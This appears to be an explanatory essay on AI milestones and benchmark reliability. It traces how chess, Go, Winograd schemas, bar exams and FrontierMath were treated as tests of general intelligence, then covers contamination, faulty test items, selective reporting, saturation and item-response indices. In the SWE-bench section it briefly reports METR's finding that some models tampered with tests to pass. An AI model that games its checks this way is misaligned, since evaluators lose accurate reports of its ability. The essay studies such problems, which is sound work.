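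In the earlier example of the company's examination, 30% of systems without general ability would pass. Anyone who says that a task requires general intelligence is in effect saying that no system without it could do the task. If that were true, a single success would prove that a system had general intelligence. Several times since the 1950s, experts have put the share of such systems that could do a task close to zero, then had to raise it once they saw how a machine did the task.

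### AI-complete tasks

Researchers informally call a task AI-complete if a machine could do it only by having general intelligence. Fanya Montalvo coined the term in the 1980s by analogy with NP-complete problems. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be quickly converted into it, so a fast way to solve it would give a fast way to solve them all. In *Turing Test as a Defining Feature of AI-Completeness* (2013), Roman Yampolskiy similarly defined a problem as AI-complete if people can solve it and any other AI problem can be quickly converted into it. The Turing test is a natural candidate because the interrogator can ask the machine to solve almost any problem that can be written down.

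Computer scientists prove that a problem in NP is NP-complete by showing how to convert a known NP-complete problem into it. Nobody has given a comparable proof for most tasks usually listed as AI-complete, such as computer vision and translation, so the label is a guess. The definition of AI-completeness also covers every possible case of a problem, while a test contains only a sample. Being able to translate any text might require most of human knowledge, but scoring well on 3,000 newspaper sentences does not.

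### Chess

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, argued in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958) that a machine that played chess well would seem to have captured what is central to human thought. They allowed that a simple and quite inhuman method might also work, but saw no sign of one. In another paper that year, quoted in Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*, Simon and Newell said there were already "machines that think, that learn and that create" and predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The best programs were still well below master level in 1968, according to AGIRecord, a website that collects such forecasts.

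Early researchers had good reason to think that chess required judgment. The information theorist Claude Shannon estimated that perfect play by exhaustive search would mean examining about 10¹²⁰ games, which is more than the number of atoms in the known universe, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. Researchers soon saw that brute-force search would not work on the computers of the time, according to the Computer History Museum, and turned to heuristics, the rules of thumb that people use. As late as 1979, Douglas Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

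In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match. It relied mainly on search, but did not search exhaustively. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so searching 12 moves ahead, six for each side, gives 35¹² or about 3 × 10¹⁸ lines of play. At 200 million positions a second, roughly Deep Blue's speed, that would take more than 500 years. Alpha-beta pruning makes the search far shorter, because once the program finds one reply that refutes a move, it skips the other replies. If it happens to examine the best moves first, it needs to search only about 2 × 35⁶ lines, or 3.7 billion, which takes about 18 seconds. Deep Blue scored the positions it reached with a formula that weighed thousands of features, such as the safety of the king.

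Deep Blue could not discuss poetry, and an IBM engineer had to move the pieces for it. As the computer scientist John McCarthy correctly observed, in a remark quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*, "Playing chess requires certain intellectual mechanisms and not others." According to Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the term "AGI" became popular partly in reaction to projects like Deep Blue. Some researchers felt that their colleagues had focused on single tasks and lost sight of building broadly capable machines.

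### Go

Go, in which two players surround territory with stones on a 19-by-19 board, replaced chess as the game thought to require general intelligence. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, so a search that took Deep Blue 18 seconds in chess would take it about four weeks in Go. A formula for who is winning is also much harder to write for Go than for chess. Two months after Kasparov's defeat, George Johnson wrote in *The New York Times* that a computer victory over a Go champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told him that such a victory might take a hundred years or more.

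In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, by four games to one. This was less than 19 years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess. DeepMind first trained a neural network on about 30 million positions from human games to predict which move a strong player would choose. That network then improved by playing against versions of itself. DeepMind used the resulting games to train a second network to estimate each side's chance of winning from a given position. During play, AlphaGo used the first network to choose which lines to explore and the second to help evaluate the positions they led to. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that in an earlier match the program evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had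 against Kasparov.

AlphaGo had something like the intuition that people thought Go required, but only for Go. Its successor AlphaZero used one learning procedure for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, but DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game.

Even within Go, such programs can be less capable than their results suggest. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, a strong program built on similar principles. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. It let KataGo surround a group of stones and then captured the surrounding stones, a threat that KataGo failed to detect. Human amateurs can easily beat this opponent, and one strong amateur learned its method and used it to beat top programs.

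### Winograd schemas

Board games have fixed rules, and everything relevant is on the board. The Winograd Schema Challenge was meant to test the ordinary knowledge that games leave out. Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern set it out in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012) as an alternative to the Turing test that did not depend on deception. A schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two:

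- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too small.

In the first sentence "it" is the trophy, and in the second it is the suitcase. Grammar does not help, since both nouns are singular and either could be big or small. A reader has to know that a thing must be smaller than whatever it goes into. Levesque and his co-authors chose sentences in which simple word associations would not reveal the answer, and they doubted that a large collection of English text would help much. They thought anything that answered correctly would very probably be doing what we would call thinking in a person.

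At a contest in 2016, the best program got 58% right, little better than guessing. Three years later, *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) reported 90% on the original schemas for RoBERTa, a language model further trained on a large set of similar problems. A language model can also try a schema with no special training, by replacing the pronoun with each noun in turn and picking the version that is more probable based on the text it was trained on. Training on a large collection of text turned out to help a great deal.

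Some of that success came from flaws in the test. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that models could beat chance on some schemas even when the part of the sentence needed to work out the answer was removed. The researchers proposed giving credit only for solving both sentences of a pair. A model that gets 70% of single sentences right may have solved as few as 40% of the pairs. Under this stricter scoring, popular language models of the time did no better than chance without special training. Davis and Morgenstern themselves co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), which accepted that machines had beaten the test but denied that this showed they had common sense. Later models are much stronger, and the denial may not hold for them, but a high score on these schemas can no longer settle whether a model has common sense.

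### Professional examinations

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of candidates. Hardly anyone had previously named the bar exam as a test of general intelligence. It was appealing because people study for years to pass it and society already accepts a pass as proof of competence. Later that month, Microsoft researchers wrote that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI, though they based this on a much wider range of examples.

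In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), Eric Martínez reexamined GPT-4's 90th-percentile ranking on the bar exam. That ranking compared GPT-4 with people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Many of them were retaking it after failing in July, and they score lower than candidates in general. Martínez compared the same GPT-4 score, 298 out of 400, with three other groups.

| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile overall | On the essays |
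|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | – |
| July candidates | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

A score of 298 was still a comfortable pass, and Martínez's estimates apply to a model from 2023, so they don't show the limits of later models. But the model was weakest on the essays, the part of the exam closest to a lawyer's work, and about 85% of those who passed would have scored higher than it on that part.

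Even if the percentile had been correct, the main inference would still have been in doubt. The bar examination does not test whether candidates can interview a client, keep track of a case for two years or recognize when a problem is beyond their ability. It can leave these skills out because people who pass can usually learn them. Mitchell points out in Scientific American that a machine with the same score may not be able to learn them, and may only be repeating its training data.

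### FrontierMath Tier 4

Research mathematics seemed less open to these objections. In November 2024, the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of new, unpublished problems by more than 60 mathematicians. In July 2025 it added Tier 4, which has 50 research-level problems. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site QbitAI (量子位), professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the Tier 4 problems, each condensing a few weeks of their own research into a question that a computer could mark. Epoch AI wrote at the time that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

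The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 at launch was about 5%. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, or 3 of the 48 private problems Epoch AI used for scoring. GPT-5 Pro later solved 6 of the 48, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The record then rose to 31% with GPT-5.2 Pro (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*) and 38% with GPT-5.4 Pro (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).

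QbitAI reports that by then OpenAI had found more errors in FrontierMath's questions than it expected while testing its models. Epoch AI used two language models to look for suspect problems, and on 11 May 2026 it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Mathematicians then checked the problems by hand, and the corrected version came out on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that this version addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which left 43, two of them public.

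Scores on the corrected set were much higher from the start. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Claude Fable 5. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. OpenAI rounds this to 98% in *GPT-6 Astra* and says the model saturates the test. According to QbitAI, Astra also solved the one problem no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated.

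The 5% and 97.6% scores are not directly comparable, because the problem set and the rules both changed. A model could lose a point for correct mathematics if a problem or its answer key contained an error. If all 19 faulty problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 31 out of 50, or 62%, on the original set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 it allowed models ten times as many tokens, the units of text they read and write, because more models were reaching the limit.

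These changes cannot explain most of the rise, however. At launch, all the models together had solved three problems. Even if they had been denied credit because of errors in all 12 problems that Epoch AI later corrected, they would have solved only 15 of 43, or 35%. A larger token budget would have helped further, but it seems very unlikely to have brought the July 2025 models anywhere near 97.6%.

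OpenAI's involvement raises another doubt, since it paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions. On the original set, though, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. Leaked answers would produce the opposite pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A high score on Tier 4 also does not mean that a model can do everything a research mathematician does. A model gets the point for a correct final answer and does not have to prove it. QbitAI reports that the few solutions at launch relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

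*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, removes the shortcut by requiring complete proofs that a computer can check. It has 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each. Astra settled two, or 3%. OpenAI has announced far more impressive results on open problems, but it chose which problems to attempt and which results to publish. Those results are compatible with the 3% score, but only the Erdős test measures how often the model fails.

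### Moravec's paradox

These tasks became milestones because people find them hard. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that human difficulty is a poor guide to what is hard for machines. He wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and their brains do it so efficiently that people do not notice the work involved. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are slow and clumsy at it, so they admire anyone who does it well.

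By this reckoning, the hard part of the 1997 chess match was physically moving the pieces, which IBM left to its engineer. Mitchell says in Scientific American that common definitions of AGI dropped the physical world as it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. The definitions narrowed to cognitive tasks, and then to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. The standard for AGI has therefore been lowered in some ways as well as raised in others.

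Moravec's paradox describes a tendency and does not predict which task AI will master next. Mathematicians had expected mathematics to be one of the last fields that AI would transform, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. One reason the change came early is that an answer in mathematics is either right or wrong, so a model can learn from its own mistakes. Chess and Go have the same advantage, because every game has a result. How easily a machine can get reliable feedback on a task may matter more than how clever a person has to be to do it.

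### Have critics moved the goalposts?

After each of these successes, someone has proposed a harder test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) recalls in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that people used to gloat over how bad language models were at mathematics. The blog abvx describes doubters who first said that models could manage contests but not serious mathematics, then turned to unsolved problems when Tier 4 scores rose. This raises the suspicion that the doubters chose their conclusion first and will always find another test to support it.

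Some arguments for discounting a machine's success deserve suspicion. If a critic takes every success as proof that the task never needed intelligence, no machine could prove the critic wrong. Knowing how a machine works is also not enough to show that it lacks intelligence. If neuroscientists explained exactly how a grandmaster chooses a move, we would not conclude that grandmasters play without intelligence.

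The other reading is that people learned something about the task. Hofstadter had made his claim about chess in print, so he had to either give it up or call Deep Blue generally intelligent. In 1996, after Deep Blue had taken a game from Kasparov, he told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't. Davis and Morgenstern likewise withdrew the claim they had made for their own test. None of them had promised to accept a pass regardless of the method, and they said openly what they had got wrong.

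When critics reject a test after a machine passes it, we need evidence other than the pass to tell whether they have learned something about the test or are moving the goalposts. For chess and Go that evidence is overwhelming, because the winning programs could do nothing else. For Winograd schemas it was the clues left in the sentences, and for the bar examination it was the weaker essays. The charge of moving the goalposts is stronger for Tier 4, because critics can't dismiss Astra's result by saying that it does only one thing. Astra wasn't built only for mathematics, and Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it came first on Epoch AI's combined index of many benchmarks, although Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead on software. But the evidence that Astra does many things comes from those other tests, since a system that was equally good at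 mathematics and could do nothing else would have got the same score on Tier 4.

If the earlier tests were insufficient, the next one should be treated with caution too. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, distinguished the tasks that AI systems had performed from the functions an intelligent system needs, such as representing and acquiring knowledge, and called the two almost independent. Experts have repeatedly misjudged which functions a task requires, so there is little reason to trust such judgments when a machine fails. Astra's failure on 66 of the 68 Erdős problems is poor evidence that it lacks general intelligence, because nearly every human would fail on all 68.

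## How benchmark scores come to misstate ability

The score on a benchmark made of stored questions may overstate or understate how well a system does the task the benchmark is named after. This can leave even the system's ability at that task in doubt, whereas nobody disputed that Deep Blue could play chess. Some causes raise scores and others lower them, and a single benchmark can be affected by both.

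### Shortcuts in the data

The questions in a benchmark often share patterns unrelated to the ability being tested. School word problems, for instance, rarely include a number that the pupil doesn't need, so a program that has learned to use every number will get many of them right without working out what is being asked. Asked how many loaves a baker sold in total if she sold 12 on Monday and 15 on Tuesday, 3 of them rye, the program may add or subtract the 3.

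Testers can find a shortcut by changing something that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the score moves. GSM-Symbolic did this by turning school mathematics questions into templates. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, reports that scores varied noticeably when only the numbers changed, and that performance fell by up to 65% when a question gained one clause that seemed relevant but wasn't. The models tested are now long out of date. Testers can also remove something that should matter. Elazar and colleagues did this and found that some models could beat chance on Winograd schemas without the words needed to solve them.

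A benchmark can also inherit patterns from the source of its questions. Bean and colleagues point out that people who write calculator-free examinations, such as the American mathematics contest AIME, pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on those questions may therefore be weak evidence of how well it handles larger numbers.

### Contamination

A model trained on the test questions can answer some of them from memory. Roig describes an early case in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. GPT-4 regularly solved problems rated "easy" that were added before 5 September 2021, but none of those added after. Comparing results on older and newer questions is a good check for memorization because a sudden drop is hard to explain otherwise, unless the newer questions are also harder.

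If testers know which questions leaked, they can leave them out. Outsiders often know only the total score and have to assume a share. Let *m* be the share of questions the model has memorized, *a* its accuracy on those, *r* its accuracy on the rest and *S* the observed score. Then *S* = *ma* + (1 − *m*)*r*, so *r* = (*S* − *ma*) / (1 − *m*). With a score of 80%, 30% of the questions memorized and every memorized answer correct, *r* = 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71%. The result depends on both assumptions:

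| Share memorized | Rest, if memorized answers are all correct | Rest, if 90% of them are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 71% | 76% |
| 50% | 60% | 70% |

Treating 71% as the model's score on new questions also assumes that the memorized questions were no easier than the rest, but widely circulated questions may well be easier. If the model could have solved 90% of the memorized questions without memorizing them, its score would have been 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 71.4%, or 77%, and contamination would have added only 3 points.

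Developers have the training data, so they could replace much of this guesswork with facts. According to Roig, a review of 30 prominent language models in October 2024 found that the developers of only 9 had reported how much their training data overlapped with the test data. Testers can also generate fresh questions. For Roig's benchmark of office tasks, a program fills 19 templates with random values and files to make 570 questions. This stops a model from recalling an answer, though its developer could still train it on the templates.

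### Faulty test items

OpenAI published two audits of coding benchmarks in 2026 that show how many faulty items can get past a careful review. Both benchmarks are based on SWE-bench, which takes real bug reports and feature requests from open-source software projects. The model is given the report or request and the code from before the human fix. It passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests, which usually come from the human programmers' work. To make SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers check each of 1,699 problems and kept 500.

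OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 of those 500 problems, which its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. In 49 of the 82, the tests required details specific to one programmer's solution. In 26, they checked for functions that the task description never mentioned, and the other 7 had miscellaneous faults. In one task, which asked for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of code, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation". That name appears nowhere in the task, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail.

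The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI examined, which were ones that o3 often failed. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the 500. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, and progress had slowed. By 1 September 2026, however, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 at 97%, with models from two other companies above 96%. A score of 97% means passing 485 problems, so even if Opus 5 passed all 418 that OpenAI had not faulted, it must also have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones.

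A score above the apparent ceiling means the ceiling was wrong, at least for that model. The engineers may have labeled some hard problems impossible. A capable model may use the conventions of the surrounding code to guess what the tests require. It may have seen the human fix in training, or it may have tampered with the test, as METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has reported of some systems. Except perhaps for the skilled guess, none of these explanations would show that the model is a better programmer than its score on sound problems suggests.

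OpenAI found direct evidence that models remembered some of the problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled a parameter that the tests required from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. Given only a problem's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of the task and the human fix word for word. These probes show that the models had seen some of the problems, but they don't measure how much this raised their scores. OpenAI ran the probes months before the 97% score and did not include Opus 5.

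OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which contains 1,865 problems from 41 actively maintained projects, according to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents examined these more closely, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the 731. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

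This audit counts a task as broken if its tests are too strict or it leaves out requirements, as before, but also if its description is misleading or its tests check too little. An incomplete fix can pass tests that check too little, so a broken task can raise a score as well as lower it. A model can therefore score above 70% even if, as estimated, 30% of the tasks are broken. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. LLM Reference, a website that collects model scores, lists 80.3% as the score of Claude Fable 5.

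Lenient tests cannot explain all of the excess. The engineers counted 65.9% of the tasks as sound and another 9.4% as flawed mainly because their tests checked too little. A model that passed all of these would score 75.3%. A model that scored 80.3% must also have passed some tasks whose tests were too strict or whose descriptions were incomplete or misleading. The possible explanations for this are the same as for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI is not a neutral auditor, because it competes with the companies whose models led these rankings, but it also reported contamination in its own models.

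Finding faulty items requires reading the questions alongside models' answers, including answers marked correct. An audit that covers only failures, like the one of SWE-bench Verified, will mostly miss tests that are too easy to satisfy. Published results for each question help reviewers decide where to look, because a question that strong models fail and weak ones pass is suspicious. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* introduces an archive for this purpose, OpenEval, with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Answer keys need the same scrutiny, as Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath showed.

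### Selective reporting

A developer can mislead people with a sound benchmark by choosing which results to publish. Suppose ten versions of a model would each average 70% over many questions, and the developer tries each on a test of 200 questions. The standard error of each score is about 3.2 points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 75% on average, by luck. If the developer publishes only that result, readers will overestimate the model's accuracy by about 5 points.

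Meta's Llama 4 is the clearest case in which an insider has admitted to something similar. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Taken together, those scores did not describe any single model. The paper also criticizes OpenAI and Epoch AI for keeping OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model, with only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Its claim that such behavior "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation" goes too far. The secrecy was a good reason to distrust the score, but it was not evidence that the score was wrong, and when Epoch AI later compared problems OpenAI had and had not seen, it found no sign of cheating in a newer model's results.

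Even honest scores are hard to compare when each developer runs its own tests. Morph, an AI company that tracks coding benchmarks, found three different scores presented as the best on SWE-bench Pro: 89.9% on a list of scores reported by developers, 61.5% on Scale AI's standardized public ranking, and 51.5% on Scale AI's private tasks. The gap does not measure exaggeration, because the top models also differed. Some of it comes from differences in the harness, the software that runs a model on the tasks. An independent tester could solve this problem by running every model under the same published conditions and releasing all the results.

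### Undefined abilities

Every cause so far assumes that a correct score exists. If nobody has said what ability a benchmark measures, there is no way to tell whether its score is too high or too low. Bean and colleagues examined how often this happens in a review of 445 benchmarks. They began with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened these down to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

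Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. About 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a widely agreed definition, and some 260 did not. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid. These percentages are approximate, because judging whether a definition is contested takes some interpretation and agreement between two reviewers who coded the same papers was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released outside these conferences.

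Bean and colleagues recommend checking what kinds of mistakes models make. If most of the errors on a reasoning test are badly formatted answers, for example, the test is partly measuring something other than reasoning. But sorting errors this way requires first defining reasoning.

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that the problem is worst when a benchmark is presented as measuring something general. The title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms follow no system, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues see the same arbitrariness in GLUE, a set of English-language tasks meant to measure general language understanding. GLUE's creators asked colleagues for ideas, received about 30, and narrowed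 them to nine or so, partly on practical grounds such as licensing and file format. ImageNet's creators took its photo categories from an existing dictionary database, and 45% of its images came from the United States, against about 1% each from China and India.

Pollsters can estimate the views of millions of people from a thousand interviews because they know which population they are sampling and choose people by a method designed to represent it. Benchmark designers can't do the same for general ability, because nobody has listed "all language tasks", and asking colleagues for ideas is not a way of sampling them. Adding more tasks to a benchmark would not solve this problem. The argument is about claims of general skill in vision or language, and Raji and colleagues explicitly set artificial general intelligence (AGI) aside, but it applies with more force to AGI, which is supposed to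 cover even more. Microsoft nevertheless said in January 2021 that beating the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, was "an important milestone toward general AI".

Raji and colleagues recommend using benchmarks for well-defined tasks in a stated setting. For broader abilities, they recommend other methods, such as searching for failures or removing parts of a system to see what each contributes.

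### Saturation

As systems improve, the top scores on a benchmark bunch together. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues measured this in 60 language benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026). Their saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's standard error. An index near 1 means that chance could easily explain the gap. They called saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

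The count of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' decision to use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, which they did to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. If the top five models on a 400-question test range from 88% to 90%, treating the 400 questions as 20 gives a saturation index of 0.96, which is very high. Using all 400 gives 0.44, which is only moderate. When the researchers recalculated the index with the actual number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, though their order changed little (a correlation of 0.92). The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

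Akhtar and colleagues found that older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated, though the trend with age alone was not statistically significant. They also concluded that keeping test questions private does not prevent saturation, but only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few to support much of a conclusion.

A saturated benchmark can still be accurate, because models that get nearly everything right on a valid test may have mastered the task. The index alone cannot show whether they have, since it would also count five models bunched at 30% as saturated, so someone has to examine the remaining errors. On SWE-bench Verified, much of the apparent limit on models in early 2026 came from the tests themselves.

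### What flawed benchmarks can still show

Defenders of benchmarks argue that inaccurate scores can still rank models correctly, which is true if the error is about the same for every model. An overly strict test that penalizes all models equally, for example, lowers their scores without changing their order. Contamination is a more serious problem because it can differ between developers. The model that scored 80% in the earlier example, with 30% of the questions memorized, would outrank an uncontaminated model that scored 75%, even though the second model does better on questions neither has seen (75% against 71%).

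A ranking that is correct for one kind of task may also be wrong for another. Roig found that newer models in Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families usually beat older ones on standard benchmarks but not always at routine office work. His employer built the office benchmark and most of the models were fairly small, so the finding needs independent confirmation.

Flawed benchmarks show large changes more reliably than small ones. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 57 points in eight months. Tasks that the engineers called broken could account for at most 34 of those points, so at least 23 came from tasks they had not faulted. Memorized fixes or a better harness could explain some of those 23 points, but probably not all. The first two models on Vals AI's list for SWE-bench Verified are only 0.6 points apart, or 3 problems out of 500. The set contains 82 faulty problems, and the 3 that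 separate the two models could easily be among them. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn that gaps this small may reflect chance, the wording of the prompt or contamination.

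## Whether many benchmarks measure one general ability

A task suite combines results from many different kinds of tasks, which can reduce some weaknesses of single tests. Deep Blue could play chess but could not have answered a bar exam question, so a suite that included both would show how narrow its ability was. One faulty answer key also has little effect on an average over forty benchmarks. Psychologists test people in a similar way, with batteries that include vocabulary, arithmetic, puzzles and memory. But someone has to choose how to combine the forty scores into one, and the combined score measures general ability only if the benchmarks all draw on some general ability.

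### Averages and item-response models

The simplest method is a plain average, which is fair only if every model is tested on every benchmark, and few are. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gathered 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is 19% of the scores a complete table would contain. With such gaps, a developer could raise its model's average by skipping the hard benchmarks. Averages of ratios, such as machine time divided by human time, have further problems.

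Item response theory avoids the problem of missing scores by estimating how hard each test is. Educational testers developed it to compare students who had taken different exams. Its basic formula is

P(success) = σ(*a*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

*C* is the ability of the person or model, *D* is the difficulty of the task, and *a* is the slope, which is how sharply the task separates those with ability just above its difficulty from those just below. When *C* equals *D*, the chance of success is 50%. When researchers apply the formula to a whole benchmark, *P* is the expected score.

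Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has a difficulty of 150, and both have a slope of 0.1. Model X takes only the easy one and scores 73%, and model Y takes only the hard one and scores 38%. A plain average puts X far ahead. Solving the formula for ability gives *C* = *D* + ln(P / (1 − P)) / *a*, which is about 140 for X and 145 for Y, so Y is more able. The difficulties come from models that have taken both benchmarks. If a third model scores 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one, the formula puts the two benchmarks 20 points apart. With real data, a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the scores.

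A benchmark's slope determines how much we can learn from its score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near its difficulty, but it is nearly useless for models far above or below it.

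The formula gives each model a single ability value, so a model that is very good at mathematics and poor at law will get a value in between that predicts both scores badly. Any evidence that models have one general ability would come from how well *C* predicts the separate scores, because a computer can calculate a value for *C* from any set of scores.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The main current use of this method is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index grew out of the work by Ho and colleagues, which Google DeepMind funded and helped write, but Epoch AI owns and runs it. Epoch AI includes a model if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes reveal little about ability. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives other models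 a range as well as a score. OpenAI's o1, for example, scores 142.7, with a 90% interval of 140.9 to 143.7. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test and warns that a score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. It adds that, in theory, a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The formula guarantees this only in the narrow sense that ten more points always multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, which is about 2.7 for a benchmark with a slope of 0.1. This doesn't show that equal steps in these odds are equal steps in intelligence. Since both fixed points on the scale are AI models, a score of 150 means "level with GPT-5" and gives no comparison with people.

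The score also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues' original method counts every score as one data point, so splitting a benchmark in two would roughly double its influence. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows how much the choice of benchmarks matters by recalculating models' abilities from software benchmarks alone or mathematics benchmarks alone.

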